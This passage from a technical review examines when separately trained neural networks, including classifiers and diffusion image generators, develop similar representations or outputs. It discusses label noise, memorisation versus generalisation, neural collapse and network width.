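Umar and Laio also compared a linear student with a ReLU student trained on the same data at S = 5. The linear student had the lower test error almost everywhere, as expected with a linear teacher. But closeness in the ReLU network's hidden layer predicted closeness in the linear network's better than the reverse. They attribute this to the greater expressive power of nonlinear networks. The linear hidden layer holds just one number per input, so the ReLU layer can be expected to hold more.

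To test real data, they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained two identical image classifiers on separate halves of the training set, a design that researchers have also applied to image generators. Each classifier had only about 10,000 parameters and learned from between 100 and 25,000 pictures, so the experiment covered both sides of the threshold. In some runs they replaced a share of the labels with random ones.

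Similarity in the last hidden layer was again lowest near the threshold, and random labels reduced it both below and above the threshold. The test error had a small peak even without added noise, which may reflect mistakes in the original labels. Results on handwritten digits were qualitatively similar. However, both classifiers in a pair started from the same weights, and the experiment doesn't show how much of their similarity came from that.

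### Changing the network instead of the data

The compression explanation is usually a claim about model size, which two other studies vary directly. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared the decision boundaries of separately trained classifiers, which are the borders between regions of input space that a network classifies differently. They took the plane of blended images that passes through three photographs and checked 2,500 points on it. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that two networks assign to the same category, averaged over 500 such planes.

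One study trained versions of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a width setting from 1 to 64, the standard size. When 20% of the labels were wrong, test error had a local minimum at width 4 and peaked at width 10, close to the interpolation threshold, where a network can just fit all its training labels. Narrow networks from different runs divided the input space into similar class regions, and so did wide ones, but around width 10 the regions broke into many small fragments that differed from run to run. With clean labels, agreement still dipped slightly, but too little to produce a peak in test error.

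Fitting wrong labels doesn't by itself fragment a network's regions. The network has to carve out a region around each mislabelled picture, but the standard-width network does this and still places those pictures well inside smooth regions. As networks widened beyond the threshold, the regions around mislabelled pictures grew while test error fell. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of the damage comes from unnecessary oscillations in a network that can only just fit its data. Networks that memorise noise can still agree with each other, at least when they memorise the same noise, as these did.

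Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in the networks' hidden layers in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*. They trained ten networks at each width on the same pictures, with different starting weights, and compared the hidden layers using a neighbour-rank measure. With noisy labels, similarity rose as the networks got wider, fell as they began to overfit, and rose again until the hidden layers were nearly equivalent. For handwritten digits with clean labels, the dip almost disappeared, as expected from the noiseless column of the table.

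Unlike the hidden layers, the outputs of wide networks trained on noisy labels (the ten numbers from which a network computes its final probabilities) continued to differ between runs, even though the runs had the same wrong labels. Somepalli and colleagues record only which category wins, so their score could easily miss such differences. The agreement between very wide hidden layers may also be less impressive than it looks, because Umar and colleagues found that these layers were close to layers with random, untrained weights.

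In both studies, similarity falls as a model approaches the point where it can store its training set and recovers beyond it, which contradicts the simple prediction that similarity falls once that point is reached. But all the networks of a given width had the same training pictures and wrong labels, so shared data could account for the recovery. Somepalli and colleagues got a similar curve when they fixed the starting weights and varied the sampling of the data, but they describe this in their appendix as a change in the order of the examples, so the networks probably didn't have separate training sets. Umar and Laio used separate sets but varied only the amount of data. A stronger test would vary the size of the networks and give each one its own data.

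### True labels and shuffled labels

An older experiment holds both size and exact fit constant. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), Morcos, Raghu and Bengio trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and five with one shared set of shuffled labels. Every network reached near-zero training error. The networks trained on true labels could generalise to new pictures, while the others could only memorise.

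Their measure finds directions in two layers along which the activations correlate as strongly as possible, then averages the correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. Rotating or stretching a layer's activations does not change the result. The early layers were equally similar in both groups, presumably because any network that processes photographs must detect edges. In the later layers, the generalising networks were much more alike than the memorising ones, though still far from identical. Two memorising networks were as different from each other as from a generalising network, even though both had learned the same labels.

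Both groups of networks had enough capacity for their data that they didn't have to discard anything. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten categories contains about 166,000 bits, and the standard version of the network has nearly 8 million parameters. The groups differed in whether their labels had a pattern to find. There are far fewer ways to predict true labels from a picture than to store arbitrary ones, so the generalising networks had less room to differ. This supports the part of the compression explanation that concerns structure in the data, but the networks found that structure without being short of capacity.

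Morcos and colleagues also varied width and found that wider networks were more similar. Across these networks, the correlation between test accuracy and the distance between representations was −0.96. They suggested that similarity could predict accuracy without a test set. Their narrowest network had 16 channels in its first layer, so all the widths were probably beyond the dip that Somepalli and colleagues later found at 10, in a range where similarity and accuracy rise together. The formulas for linear students show why the prediction might fail outside that range.

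The training procedure also mattered. When Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of one design with different starting weights and step sizes, the representations fell into five clusters that corresponded to the step sizes. Somepalli and colleagues raised the reproducibility of ResNet-18 from 80% to 84% by switching the training method from Adam to stochastic gradient descent, and to 87% by adding a procedure that favours solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights.

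### Similarity appears in the first epoch

All of these comparisons use networks at the end of training. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) followed pairs of image networks from before training through ten epochs (passes through the training set). They rotated one network's representation to match the other's as closely as possible, then measured the correlation between the two. Nearly all of the eventual similarity appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy levelled off.

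Untrained networks are already somewhat similar, especially in their early layers, but not enough to explain the result. Training raised the average score by about 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half. The timing was much the same on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, and on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000. The timing also held for vision transformers and for networks that learned without labels. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, similarity between runs peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens (word fragments) out of 300 billion. It then levelled off or fell slightly, while the model kept getting better at predicting text.

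Kapoor and colleagues compared partly trained networks with fully trained ones to test whether two networks look alike early on because they are passing through the same stages on the way to a common solution. The similarity still appeared mostly in the first epoch, so the early representation already resembled the final one. They conclude that the statistics of the inputs, the design of the network and the early course of training mostly explain the similarity. They see this as a challenge to both the contravariance principle and the proposal of Huh and colleagues, because both attribute similarity to the small number of solutions that perform well.

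The timing alone doesn't rule out that the task had an influence. In one epoch of ImageNet, a network makes thousands of corrections and learns a good deal about the categories. Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure when within the epoch the similarity arises, and they acknowledge that their measures might miss later changes. The networks trained without labels are better evidence because they show that category labels aren't necessary for the similarity, but those networks had a training task too.

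The result is harder to explain by full storage. After one epoch, a network has processed each picture once and is nowhere near fitting the whole set, so most of the similarity must arise before exact fit is possible. That could still count as limited capacity if capacity means training time, because a large network early in training can have learned only the strongest regularities. But the similarity can't come from a shortage of parameters or from a late stage of training in which networks discard details they had stored.

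If early training has the most influence on a representation, networks that start differently should stay different even after they reach the same performance. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports this for 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same training for 10,000 more updates. Afterward, accuracies within a pair differed by an average of 0.25 percentage points, and the two networks disagreed on fewer than 3% of their predictions. A score for how strongly their hidden layers still reflected the earlier history, where zero means no trace, was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.16).

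## Image generators trained on separate sets of photographs

Image generators allow a test that doesn't depend on labels. Researchers train two of them on separate sets of photographs, give both the same random noise, and compare the pictures they make. They can also check directly for memorisation by looking for pictures that copy training photographs.

### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

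A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a photograph x and adds random noise of strength σ to get a noisy picture y. The network, or denoiser, produces an estimate f(y) of the original, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To generate a picture, a sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step towards the denoiser's current estimate, often adding a little fresh noise each time. The steps follow the score function, which gives the direction in which noisy pictures become more probable fastest:

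score(y) = (f(y) − y) / σ²

The denoiser determines the score, and the score at all noise levels determines which pictures the model generates. Two models with the same denoiser will turn the same noise into the same picture.

The best estimate is the average of all the photographs that could have produced the noisy image y, weighted by how probable each one is given y. Training supplies only a finite set of photographs, so the estimate with the lowest training error averages only those. Each training photograph xᵢ gets a weight proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²). Suppose the training set has two photographs of one pixel each, with brightness 2 and 8, and the noisy pixel has brightness 4. At σ = 10, the weighted average is about 4.9, a blend of the two. At σ = 1, it is 2.01, nearly a copy of the first photograph.

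A diffusion model that minimised its training error exactly would only reproduce its training photographs, because sampling ends at low noise. An exact fit is therefore more damaging here than for the classifiers in the previous section, which could fit every label and still do well on new pictures. A diffusion model can generate new images only if it doesn't reach the minimum, either because it lacks the capacity or because training ends before it gets there.

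### From copying to agreement

In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping parts of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Before training, they removed near-duplicates and reduced the photographs to 80 by 80 pixels. Each network trained on between 1 and 100,000 photographs, increasing by factors of ten. The networks were UNets with 7.6 million parameters. UNets process a picture at several resolutions.

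With up to 100 photographs, each network reproduced its own training photographs almost exactly, so the two networks in a pair generated different faces. With 1,000, the pictures still resembled training photographs but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled their training photographs, and they removed noise from new photographs as well as from the ones they had trained on.

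The researchers found the same transition with photographs of bedrooms and with a second network design that had only 700,000 parameters. Even with the most data, the agreement wasn't perfect, because for some starting noise the two networks followed the same path for about half of the process and then ended at different faces.

The UNets almost certainly couldn't have stored the largest set. At one byte per pixel, 100,000 grey pictures of this size take up 640 megabytes, while 7.6 million 32-bit parameters hold at most about 30 megabytes. To store the set, a network would have to compress the photographs more than twentyfold and use every bit of its parameters. A hundred photographs take up only 0.64 megabytes. This experiment therefore fits the compression explanation well, since the networks copied their photographs when they had room to store them and agreed with each other when they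 didn't.

Two later studies narrow the claim that the two networks produce the same picture from the same noise. The original sampler adds fresh noise at every step, and both networks received the same sequence of it. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, reran the original networks, varying the starting noise and the later noise separately. They measured similarity by the cosine between two pictures, which is 1 when the pictures match except for overall brightness. The average was 0.91 when the later noise was the same and 0.02 when it was different. Changing only the starting noise had little effect. The later noise therefore largely determines which face appears, especially the noise added in the middle of the process.

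The networks trained on 100 photographs also received the same noise but produced different faces, so shared noise alone doesn't explain the agreement. Other researchers have also found agreement when using deterministic samplers, which add no noise after the start.

Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, replicated the result with 100,000 photographs per network, then tested both networks on photographs with only slight noise. At high noise, the two networks' corrections pointed in nearly the same direction. At σ = 0.001, the lowest level tested, the cosine similarity between them was only 0.55. The original sampler stopped at σ = 0.05, so it never used the denoisers where they differ most. The networks also denoised poorly there, and at very low noise their output drifted away from the clean photograph. The networks therefore agree on the visible content of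 a picture but much less on its finest detail.

### Models that agree because they memorise

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained the two networks in each pair on different photographs, whereas Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared models trained on the same photographs, from CIFAR-10. They gave both models the same 10,000 starting noises and measured how often the two resulting pictures were nearly the same, using a network built to detect copied images. They varied the size of the models and of the training set.

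Agreement between models was high for small training sets, fell as the sets grew, and then rose again. On small sets, the models copied their training photographs. The weighted average that minimises training error depends only on those photographs and the noise level, so it is the same for every network able to learn it. Zhang and colleagues generated pictures directly from this formula, and models trained on small sets made very similar ones. On medium-sized sets, the models had presumably memorised only part of their data, and different networks can fall short of an exact fit in different ways.

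On the full dataset, the models agreed while generating new pictures. Among seven popular models, which included UNets and transformers and had different training methods, even the least similar pair had a similarity score of 0.7. When the researchers trained one model on pictures generated by another, the two scored 0.80.

Combining these results with those for separate data gives four cases:

| Training photographs | Both models memorise | Both models generalise |
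|---|---|---|
| The same | They agree, because an exact fit to one training set has only one solution | They agree |
| Separate sets from one source | They disagree, and each reproduces its own photographs | They agree, apart from fine detail |

Interpolation prevents agreement only when the training data differ, as with the linear students in the previous section. The prediction that similarity falls once models can store their training sets therefore applies only to models trained on separate sets. Models trained on the same public dataset can agree by storing the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence that they have learned the structure of the source.

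### Large networks that agree until they start to copy

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) found that networks with plenty of parameters can agree even when their training data differ, so agreement doesn't require a shortage of parameters. The paper's model for CIFAR-10 had about half a billion parameters, or 2 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Its largest training set had 16,384 small photographs, or about 50 megabytes. After long training, all the images the model generated from the smaller sets were copies of training photographs, as were about 1% of those it generated from the largest.

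The copying began late, however. Errors on training photographs and on new photographs fell together at first, then separated, and copies began to appear after that. When the researchers stopped training the model that used 16,384 photographs at the point of separation, it produced no copies, and its pictures were the best of the run by a standard measure of quality and variety.

They then trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and compared their pictures throughout training, using the same starting and later noise for both. Until memorisation began, the two models generated nearly identical pictures. Afterwards their pictures steadily diverged, and each model's output moved closer to its own training photographs. Only the length of training changed, so neither the number of parameters nor the data can explain the divergence.

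*Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports experiments on separate sets of CelebA faces, but in these the two models' outputs begin to diverge before the error on new photographs starts to rise. The paper suggests that models learn the same coarse structure from any sample, while the finer features they learn depend increasingly on the particular photographs, even when learning those features still lowers the error.

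Models can also agree when they are wrong. The faces on which Favero and colleagues' two models agreed were often not fully coherent. To study this, the researchers trained models on strings from an artificial grammar with five levels of rules. Learning all five levels takes roughly 10,000 strings, but each model had 1,024. The models learned the lower levels and produced strings that were correct locally but not as a whole. Their strings followed the deepest rules only once the models began to copy their training data. Before that point, two models trained on separate strings made very similar predictions. They had learned the same incomplete approximation, so agreement alone can't show that models have found the true structure of their data.

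### Why a short training run acts like a small network

In all of Favero and colleagues' experiments, the number of training steps before memorisation began was roughly proportional to the size of the training set. This held for models trained on photographs, for a model trained on Wikipedia text, and for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, when they trained it further on a small set.

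*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) reports that memorisation starts later in proportion to the size of the training set, even when every training step uses the full set. The number of times the network processes each photograph does not seem to explain this delay. Using the full set instead of a small batch at each step made the network process each photograph far more often, but memorisation began after nearly the same number of steps.

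Favero and colleagues explain the delay using kernel regression, a simpler learning method that they can analyse mathematically. They split the score that fits the training set exactly into two parts. One part is the score of the source, which is the same for every sample. The other is a correction that, close to each training photograph, points towards that photograph. In kernel regression, gradient descent learns each pattern at its own rate λ, and after τ steps it has learned the share

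1 − exp(−λτ)

λ doesn't depend on P, the number of training photographs, for the patterns in the source's score. The correction around a single photograph matters for only 1/P of the training data, so its λ is proportional to 1/P. Memorisation time therefore grows at least in proportion to P.

Suppose a model learns shared patterns at a rate of 1/1,000 per step and corrections for individual photographs at a rate of 1/(10P), where P is the number of training photographs. After 5,000 steps on 2,000 photographs, it has learned over 99% of the shared patterns and 22% of the corrections. With 20,000 photographs, the share of patterns learned is the same, but the share of corrections falls to 2.5%. A model stopped after 5,000 steps on the larger set has therefore learned little that is specific to its own photographs, however many parameters it has.

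Limited training time therefore has much the same effect as limited capacity. Like the water-filling rule for dividing bits among components, it gives some patterns priority, and the source determines which ones. But a limit on time is temporary, because a large network will store its training set if training continues, while a small one never can. Like the early similarity between image networks in the previous section, agreement between large generators supports the compression explanation only if capacity is defined to include training time.

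Bonnaire and colleagues trained UNets on small greyscale CelebA photographs and measured when the networks began to generate good faces and when they began to copy their training data. A network with 4 million parameters needed about 100,000 steps to generate good faces, regardless of training set size. Copying began after about 300 steps per training photograph, so with 1,000 photographs it would begin at around 300,000 steps. With fewer than about 330 photographs, the network would start copying before it could generate good faces.

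Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the number of parameters from 1 million to 16 million. Wider networks learned to generate good faces sooner and started copying sooner, in the same proportion. The smallest training set that allowed good pictures without copying therefore hardly depended on the size of the network. This fits poorly with a version of the compression explanation based on parameter count, which predicts that a larger network needs more data to avoid memorising. That prediction should hold only for very long training. Beyond some number of photographs, a network can't fit them all however long it trains, and they expect this number to be higher for larger networks. They measured copying and error in single models and did not compare pairs of models.

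Limited parameters and limited training time could both have kept networks from copying their photographs in the original experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, but a rough calculation points to parameters. They trained for 1,000 passes in batches of 512, so every network with 1,000 or more photographs got about two training steps per photograph. If only the number of steps per photograph mattered, the networks with 100,000 photographs should have copied about as much as those with 1,000, but they copied far less. For the large networks of Favero and colleagues, training time is the better explanation. It would also account for a smaller result from Emmerling and colleagues, who found that two networks, each trained for 50 passes on only 500 butterfly pictures, generated similar butterflies.

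### What the architecture contributes

A limit on capacity or time prevents a network from fitting its photographs exactly, but it doesn't determine which approximation the network learns instead. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute this to the network's inductive bias, meaning the preference for some solutions over others that comes from its design and training. They looked at how a trained denoiser treats small changes to a noisy picture. Close to a given picture y, their denoisers act as

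f(y) = Σ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ

where each eₖ is a pattern of pixels, ⟨y, eₖ⟩ is the amount of that pattern in the picture, and λₖ is the share the denoiser keeps. For faces, the patterns with large λₖ were waves that ran along the outlines of the face and across its smooth areas.

The researchers tested whether the networks favour such patterns even when they don't suit the data. On artificial images of smooth regions with smooth outlines, for which similar patterns are known to be nearly ideal, the networks performed close to the theoretical optimum. The researchers then used pictures of a single disk that varied in position, size and the brightness of disk and background. Such a picture can change in five ways, so at low noise an ideal denoiser keeps five patterns. The networks kept those five but also some unnecessary waves, which let noise through. When the researchers scrambled the pixels of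 every face in the same way, performance dropped sharply, although an ideal denoiser could have unscrambled them and done as well as before.

These experiments are good evidence that the networks have a bias and that it suits photographs. They are less direct evidence that the bias causes the agreement, because the researchers didn't check whether two networks trained on separate sets of disks or scrambled faces would agree less.

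Later work attributes more of the agreement between generators to their data. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) starts with a linear denoiser, which can learn only the average of its photographs and how their pixels vary together. Along a principal component with variance v, it keeps a share v/(v + σ²) of the noisy picture's deviation from the average, where σ² is the variance of the noise. For the four-component source used earlier in the report, with variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25 and noise of variance 1, the shares are 94%, 80%, 50% and 20%. Two large samples from one source have nearly the same average and variances, so they produce nearly the same linear denoiser.

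Wang and colleagues trained a UNet and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces. From the same noise, all four networks generated faces similar to one another and to the linear denoiser's. When the researchers instead divided the photographs so that the two sets had different averages or variances, the networks agreed much less. These results strongly support the explanation from shared data, although the two sets shared statistics rather than photographs. The similarity between the UNets' and transformers' faces also suggests that the agreement doesn't depend on the UNets' convolutions, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues had proposed as the source of the wave patterns.

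The linear account is incomplete, though. The deep networks differed from each other far more than the theory predicts for linear ones, and a picture's closeness to the linear prediction correlated only weakly (0.24) with how well two networks agreed on it. The theory does predict that models need many more photographs to agree on components with small variance, which fits the disagreement over fine detail.

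Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, make limited information the central assumption. In the main version of their model, each pixel has access only to a small patch of the noisy picture around it. The model compares that patch with the same place in every training photograph and averages the pixel's values there, giving more weight to photographs that match better. The researchers prove that, for large datasets and under mild assumptions, the model memorises when

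information in the patch about the original picture > log(number of training photographs)

and generalises otherwise. With 2,048 photographs the limit is 11 bits, and with 100,000 it is about 16.6. A patch that carries more information than this is enough to identify a single training photograph, and the pixel then copies it. With less information, many photographs remain possible, and the pixel takes an average that would be much the same for another sample.

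This model keeps every training photograph in full, so its storage isn't limited. But each pixel receives only limited information about the current input, a constraint closer to layer width than to the number of parameters. With well-chosen patches, the model also predicted the individual pictures that real UNets and transformers generated early in training, typically accounting for 85% to 93% of the variation between pixels. Its predictions were best when the networks had made 10 to 30 passes through the data, and slowly got worse after that. The model doesn't explain why a transformer, in which any part of a picture can affect any other, behaves as though it used small patches. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out other biases from architecture and training.

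Architecture seems to matter more when the input is unlike the training data. Zhang and colleagues had several models fill in missing parts of pictures. Results from UNets agreed with each other, as did results from transformers, but agreement between the two types dropped markedly. The researchers suspect that this task gives the networks a kind of noisy picture that was absent from their training, though the sampling method could also be responsible. If they are right about the unfamiliar inputs, the training data determine what a network does with ordinary photographs, and its architecture has more influence on what it does with other inputs.

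### The same function with unknown insides

These experiments all compare networks' outputs, either the pictures they generate or the corrections they make to a noisy picture. None compares activations in the hidden layers, so they test shared representations only indirectly. Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still represent their inputs differently, as networks A and C do in the first section.

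Diffusion models are also especially likely to agree with one another. Zhang and colleagues found little agreement between generators of two older kinds, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, which turn a short random code into a picture. Wang and colleagues point out that rotating all the codes of such a generator, and adjusting the network to match, does not change the range of pictures it can produce. Two equally good generators can therefore assign different pictures to the same code. This cannot happen with diffusion models, because the noise is laid out in the same pixels as the picture and the source determines the best output for every noisy input. Hidden layers can vary in the way the codes do, so they resemble the older generators more closely than they resemble diffusion models.

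The wave patterns that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found describe how a network's output responds to changes in its input. Two networks that compute the same function would have the same patterns even if their hidden layers represented images differently. The patterns therefore imply at most that the hidden layers of both networks carry the information their shared output depends on. The experiments don't determine how the layers encode it.

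## Networks with capacity to spare that still agree

Classifiers that have already fitted every training label, very wide networks, and deep linear networks of any sufficient width can all end up with matching hidden layers. If limited capacity is what makes networks alike, networks with ample capacity should differ, so these cases count against the compression explanation. However, something other than size restricts the networks in each case, so a defender of that explanation can reply that their effective capacity is small.

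### Neural collapse

Classifiers usually go on training after they label every training picture correctly. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which also depends on the network's confidence and so can keep falling. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in 480 networks, using three common designs, seven collections of pictures and a range of step sizes. They named the change they found in the last hidden layer neural collapse. It has four parts:

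- The activations for pictures of one class draw together until they nearly coincide with the class's average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, approach equal lengths and equal angles, with the angles as wide as possible.
- The output weights for each class come to point in the same direction as that class's average.
- The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest average.

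The angle follows from the symmetry. With C classes of equal size, the centred averages m₁ to m_C add up to zero. If each has length r and every pair has the same cosine c, then

0 = ‖m₁ + … + m_C‖² = C r² + C(C − 1) r² c, so c = −1/(C − 1)

For three classes the cosine is −0.5 and the averages form an equilateral triangle. For ten classes it is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees, and for a thousand the averages are almost perpendicular to each other.

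Two fully collapsed classifiers with the same labels have last layers that differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, so their CKA on the training images is 1. But the arrangement of the classes depends only on how many there are. Cats are exactly as far from dogs as from lorries, and ten breeds of dog would be arranged the same way as ten kinds of vehicle. The networks share the labels and the even spacing between them, but that spacing doesn't reflect which classes resemble each other.

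Differences within a class shrink towards zero but remain meaningful. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained a network on the five coarse labels until it converged. They could still recover the original ten classes by clustering the activations. These small differences matter for measuring similarity. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so in a collapsed layer an image's ten nearest neighbours all belong to its own class. Nearest-neighbour overlap then depends entirely on differences within classes, which barely affect CKA.

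The shared arrangement also holds mostly for the training pictures. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier does not collapse in the same way on new pictures, and that stronger collapse in training sometimes accompanies worse performance on new pictures and new tasks. However, Wu and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* that a wide three-layer network can reach both within-class collapse and near-zero test loss if the classes are well separated.

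Networks can collapse even when there is no pattern to learn. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) gave every CIFAR-10 picture a random label. Networks that were wide enough memorised the labels and collapsed, and wider ones tended to collapse further. This seems to conflict with Morcos and colleagues' finding that networks trained on the same shuffled labels had dissimilar later layers. If those networks had fully collapsed, their last hidden layers would have matched on the training pictures. Either they had not fully collapsed, or the dissimilarity was in other layers or on other pictures.

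### Whether collapse is compression

A fully collapsed layer passes on only the class of the current picture. For ten classes that is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, although a layer with hundreds of neurons could carry far more. In this sense the training objective compresses the input, but the parameters need not have compressed the training set at all. In the experiment with random labels, they stored 50,000 arbitrary answers.

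Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, show how a layer can lose information that it has room to keep. They study networks with a wide first layer and at least two linear layers at the end, trained with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Once such a network fits its labels almost exactly, it produces nearly the same output for all pictures of a class. Any remaining differences between those pictures in the last hidden layer must lie along directions that the output weights filter out. Weight decay balances the strengths of neighbouring linear layers, and a balanced layer sends almost nothing in a direction that the next layer filters out, so the differences nearly vanish.

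It is less clear whether collapse requires weight decay. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) proves that idealised gradient descent can reach collapse without it, but in a simplified model that treats the last layer's activations as freely adjustable. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained about 3,900 small image classifiers and found that weight decay was necessary for collapse in training runs of practical length.

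The form of the weight decay mattered too. Of two closely related training methods, Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling each weight's correction, while AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. Networks trained with Adam often collapsed, but those trained with AdamW generally stayed well short of collapse. When Zhao and colleagues kept the total weight decay fixed and gradually moved it from AdamW's form to Adam's, collapse grew steadily stronger while accuracy on held-out pictures hardly changed.

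AdamW's failure is partly in the output weights rather than the representation. In the AdamW run that came closest to full collapse, the representations of pictures in the same class drew together, and the class averages spread out at least as evenly as under any other method. Only the output weights failed to line up with the class averages.

### Why chance differences shrink with width

Very wide networks can agree for a statistical reason. In a layer with N neurons, the entry for inputs x and x′ in the table that CKA uses, divided by N, is an average over neurons:

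K(x, x′) = (1/N) × [φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + … + φ_N(x)φ_N(x′)]

Here φᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i. Each neuron starts from its own random weights. If one neuron's product typically varies by 1 between random starts, the average over 100 neurons varies by about 0.1, and the average over 10,000 neurons by about 0.01. Two wide networks can therefore have almost the same table even if no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other.

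Neurons affect one another's corrections during training, which could in principle spoil this. But in a suitably scaled wide network, they do so only through averages over whole layers, and these averages barely vary between runs. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) describes the infinite-width limit, in which the neurons stay statistically independent and the tables follow a fixed course through training. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) cites proofs that real networks approach such limits with an error proportional to 1/√N.

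This argument covers only differences due to chance. Two networks approach the same table if they have the same design, training data and settings, but a transformer and a convolutional network generally have different limits. The argument also applies to wide networks before any training, so a match between them may mean little. Under some ways of scaling the starting weights and step sizes, the hidden layers of a very wide network hardly change during training, which theorists call the lazy regime. Two lazy networks match because neither has learned new features. The near-random hidden layers that Umar and colleagues found in their widest networks look like an example.

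In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues avoided the lazy regime by scaling the starting weights and step sizes so that features keep changing at any width. They trained image classifiers and language models of many widths, mostly using each example only once. Beyond a certain width, the networks had nearly the same loss throughout training and gave nearly the same outputs on individual test examples. CKA with the widest network rose towards 1 as width increased. In language models, the attention matrices, which record how strongly each word draws on the others, also became nearly identical.

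The width that networks needed to match wider ones depended on the task. For a set of five million small pictures, 128 channels per layer were almost enough for a full pass through the data. Networks trained on ImageNet needed about 512 channels, and language models trained on Wikipedia articles needed a width of about 4,000. On these two harder tasks, narrower networks diverged from wider ones as training continued.

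The drift was partly systematic. Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of many narrow networks with different starting weights to remove chance differences, and the average still performed worse than a single wide network. In a simplified model, they traced this gap to the narrow networks' features, which suited the task less well and made parts of it slower to learn. This favours the ample-capacity view, since extra width changes what the networks learn and brings them closer together.

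### Wide networks that do not agree

The agreement weakened when the networks trained repeatedly on the same examples. When Vyas and colleagues used 200,000 pictures, networks of different widths converged in their performance on new pictures but still differed in how closely they fitted the training data. With 50,000 pictures and half the labels wrong, even performance on new pictures varied substantially with width, and some groups of narrow networks beat groups of wider ones. Wide networks therefore agreed best when they had little chance to memorise individual examples. The early agreement between image generators also ended as they began to copy their training photographs.

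*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) links spare capacity more directly to differences between networks. In the larger image classifiers it studied, a long run of consecutive layers had almost the same representation, dominated by a single principal component. The researchers called this a block structure. Layers outside the block were often similar across networks of different width and depth, but the block itself differed even between training runs of the same design. When the researchers reduced the training set without changing the design, blocks appeared in narrower networks than before. The block structure therefore depended on capacity relative to the data rather than size alone, as the compression explanation predicts.

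However, removing some of the layers in these blocks had little effect on accuracy. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so one dominant but unimportant component can make two networks look very different. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) adds that hidden features change dramatically as networks grow relative to their data, in ways that are hard to explain from the networks' state before training. The theory of very wide networks therefore cannot fully explain large networks in practice. Nguyen and colleagues trained for many passes on fixed datasets, while Vyas and colleagues mostly used fresh data and a special scaling, and it is unclear which difference matters more.

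Spare width can also help networks agree by giving classes more room. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and must separate cats, dogs, lorries and ships. An even arrangement places the four class averages at the corners of a square, so each class has two near neighbours and one opposite. One network may put lorries opposite cats, while another puts dogs opposite cats. Both separate the classes equally well, but the CKA between their class averages is only 0.5. The labels alone don't favour either square, though similarities between the pictures could. With a third neuron, the averages can form a regular tetrahedron, in which every pair is equally far apart. Swapping two classes then only reflects the arrangement, which CKA ignores, so the CKA is 1.

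Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) used rearrangements of this kind in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* to prove that two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss even though no linear map relates their representations. They found a similar mismatch between well-trained CIFAR-10 networks. On artificial data, wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar representations.

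### How gradient noise selects a representation

*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* argues that sufficiently expressive models must learn the same function when they have enough data, but networks that learn the same function can still have different hidden layers. Ziyin and Chuang explain why the hidden layers also agree in deep linear networks, using the fact that stochastic gradient descent adds a second term, the average squared gradient, to the average error it minimizes.

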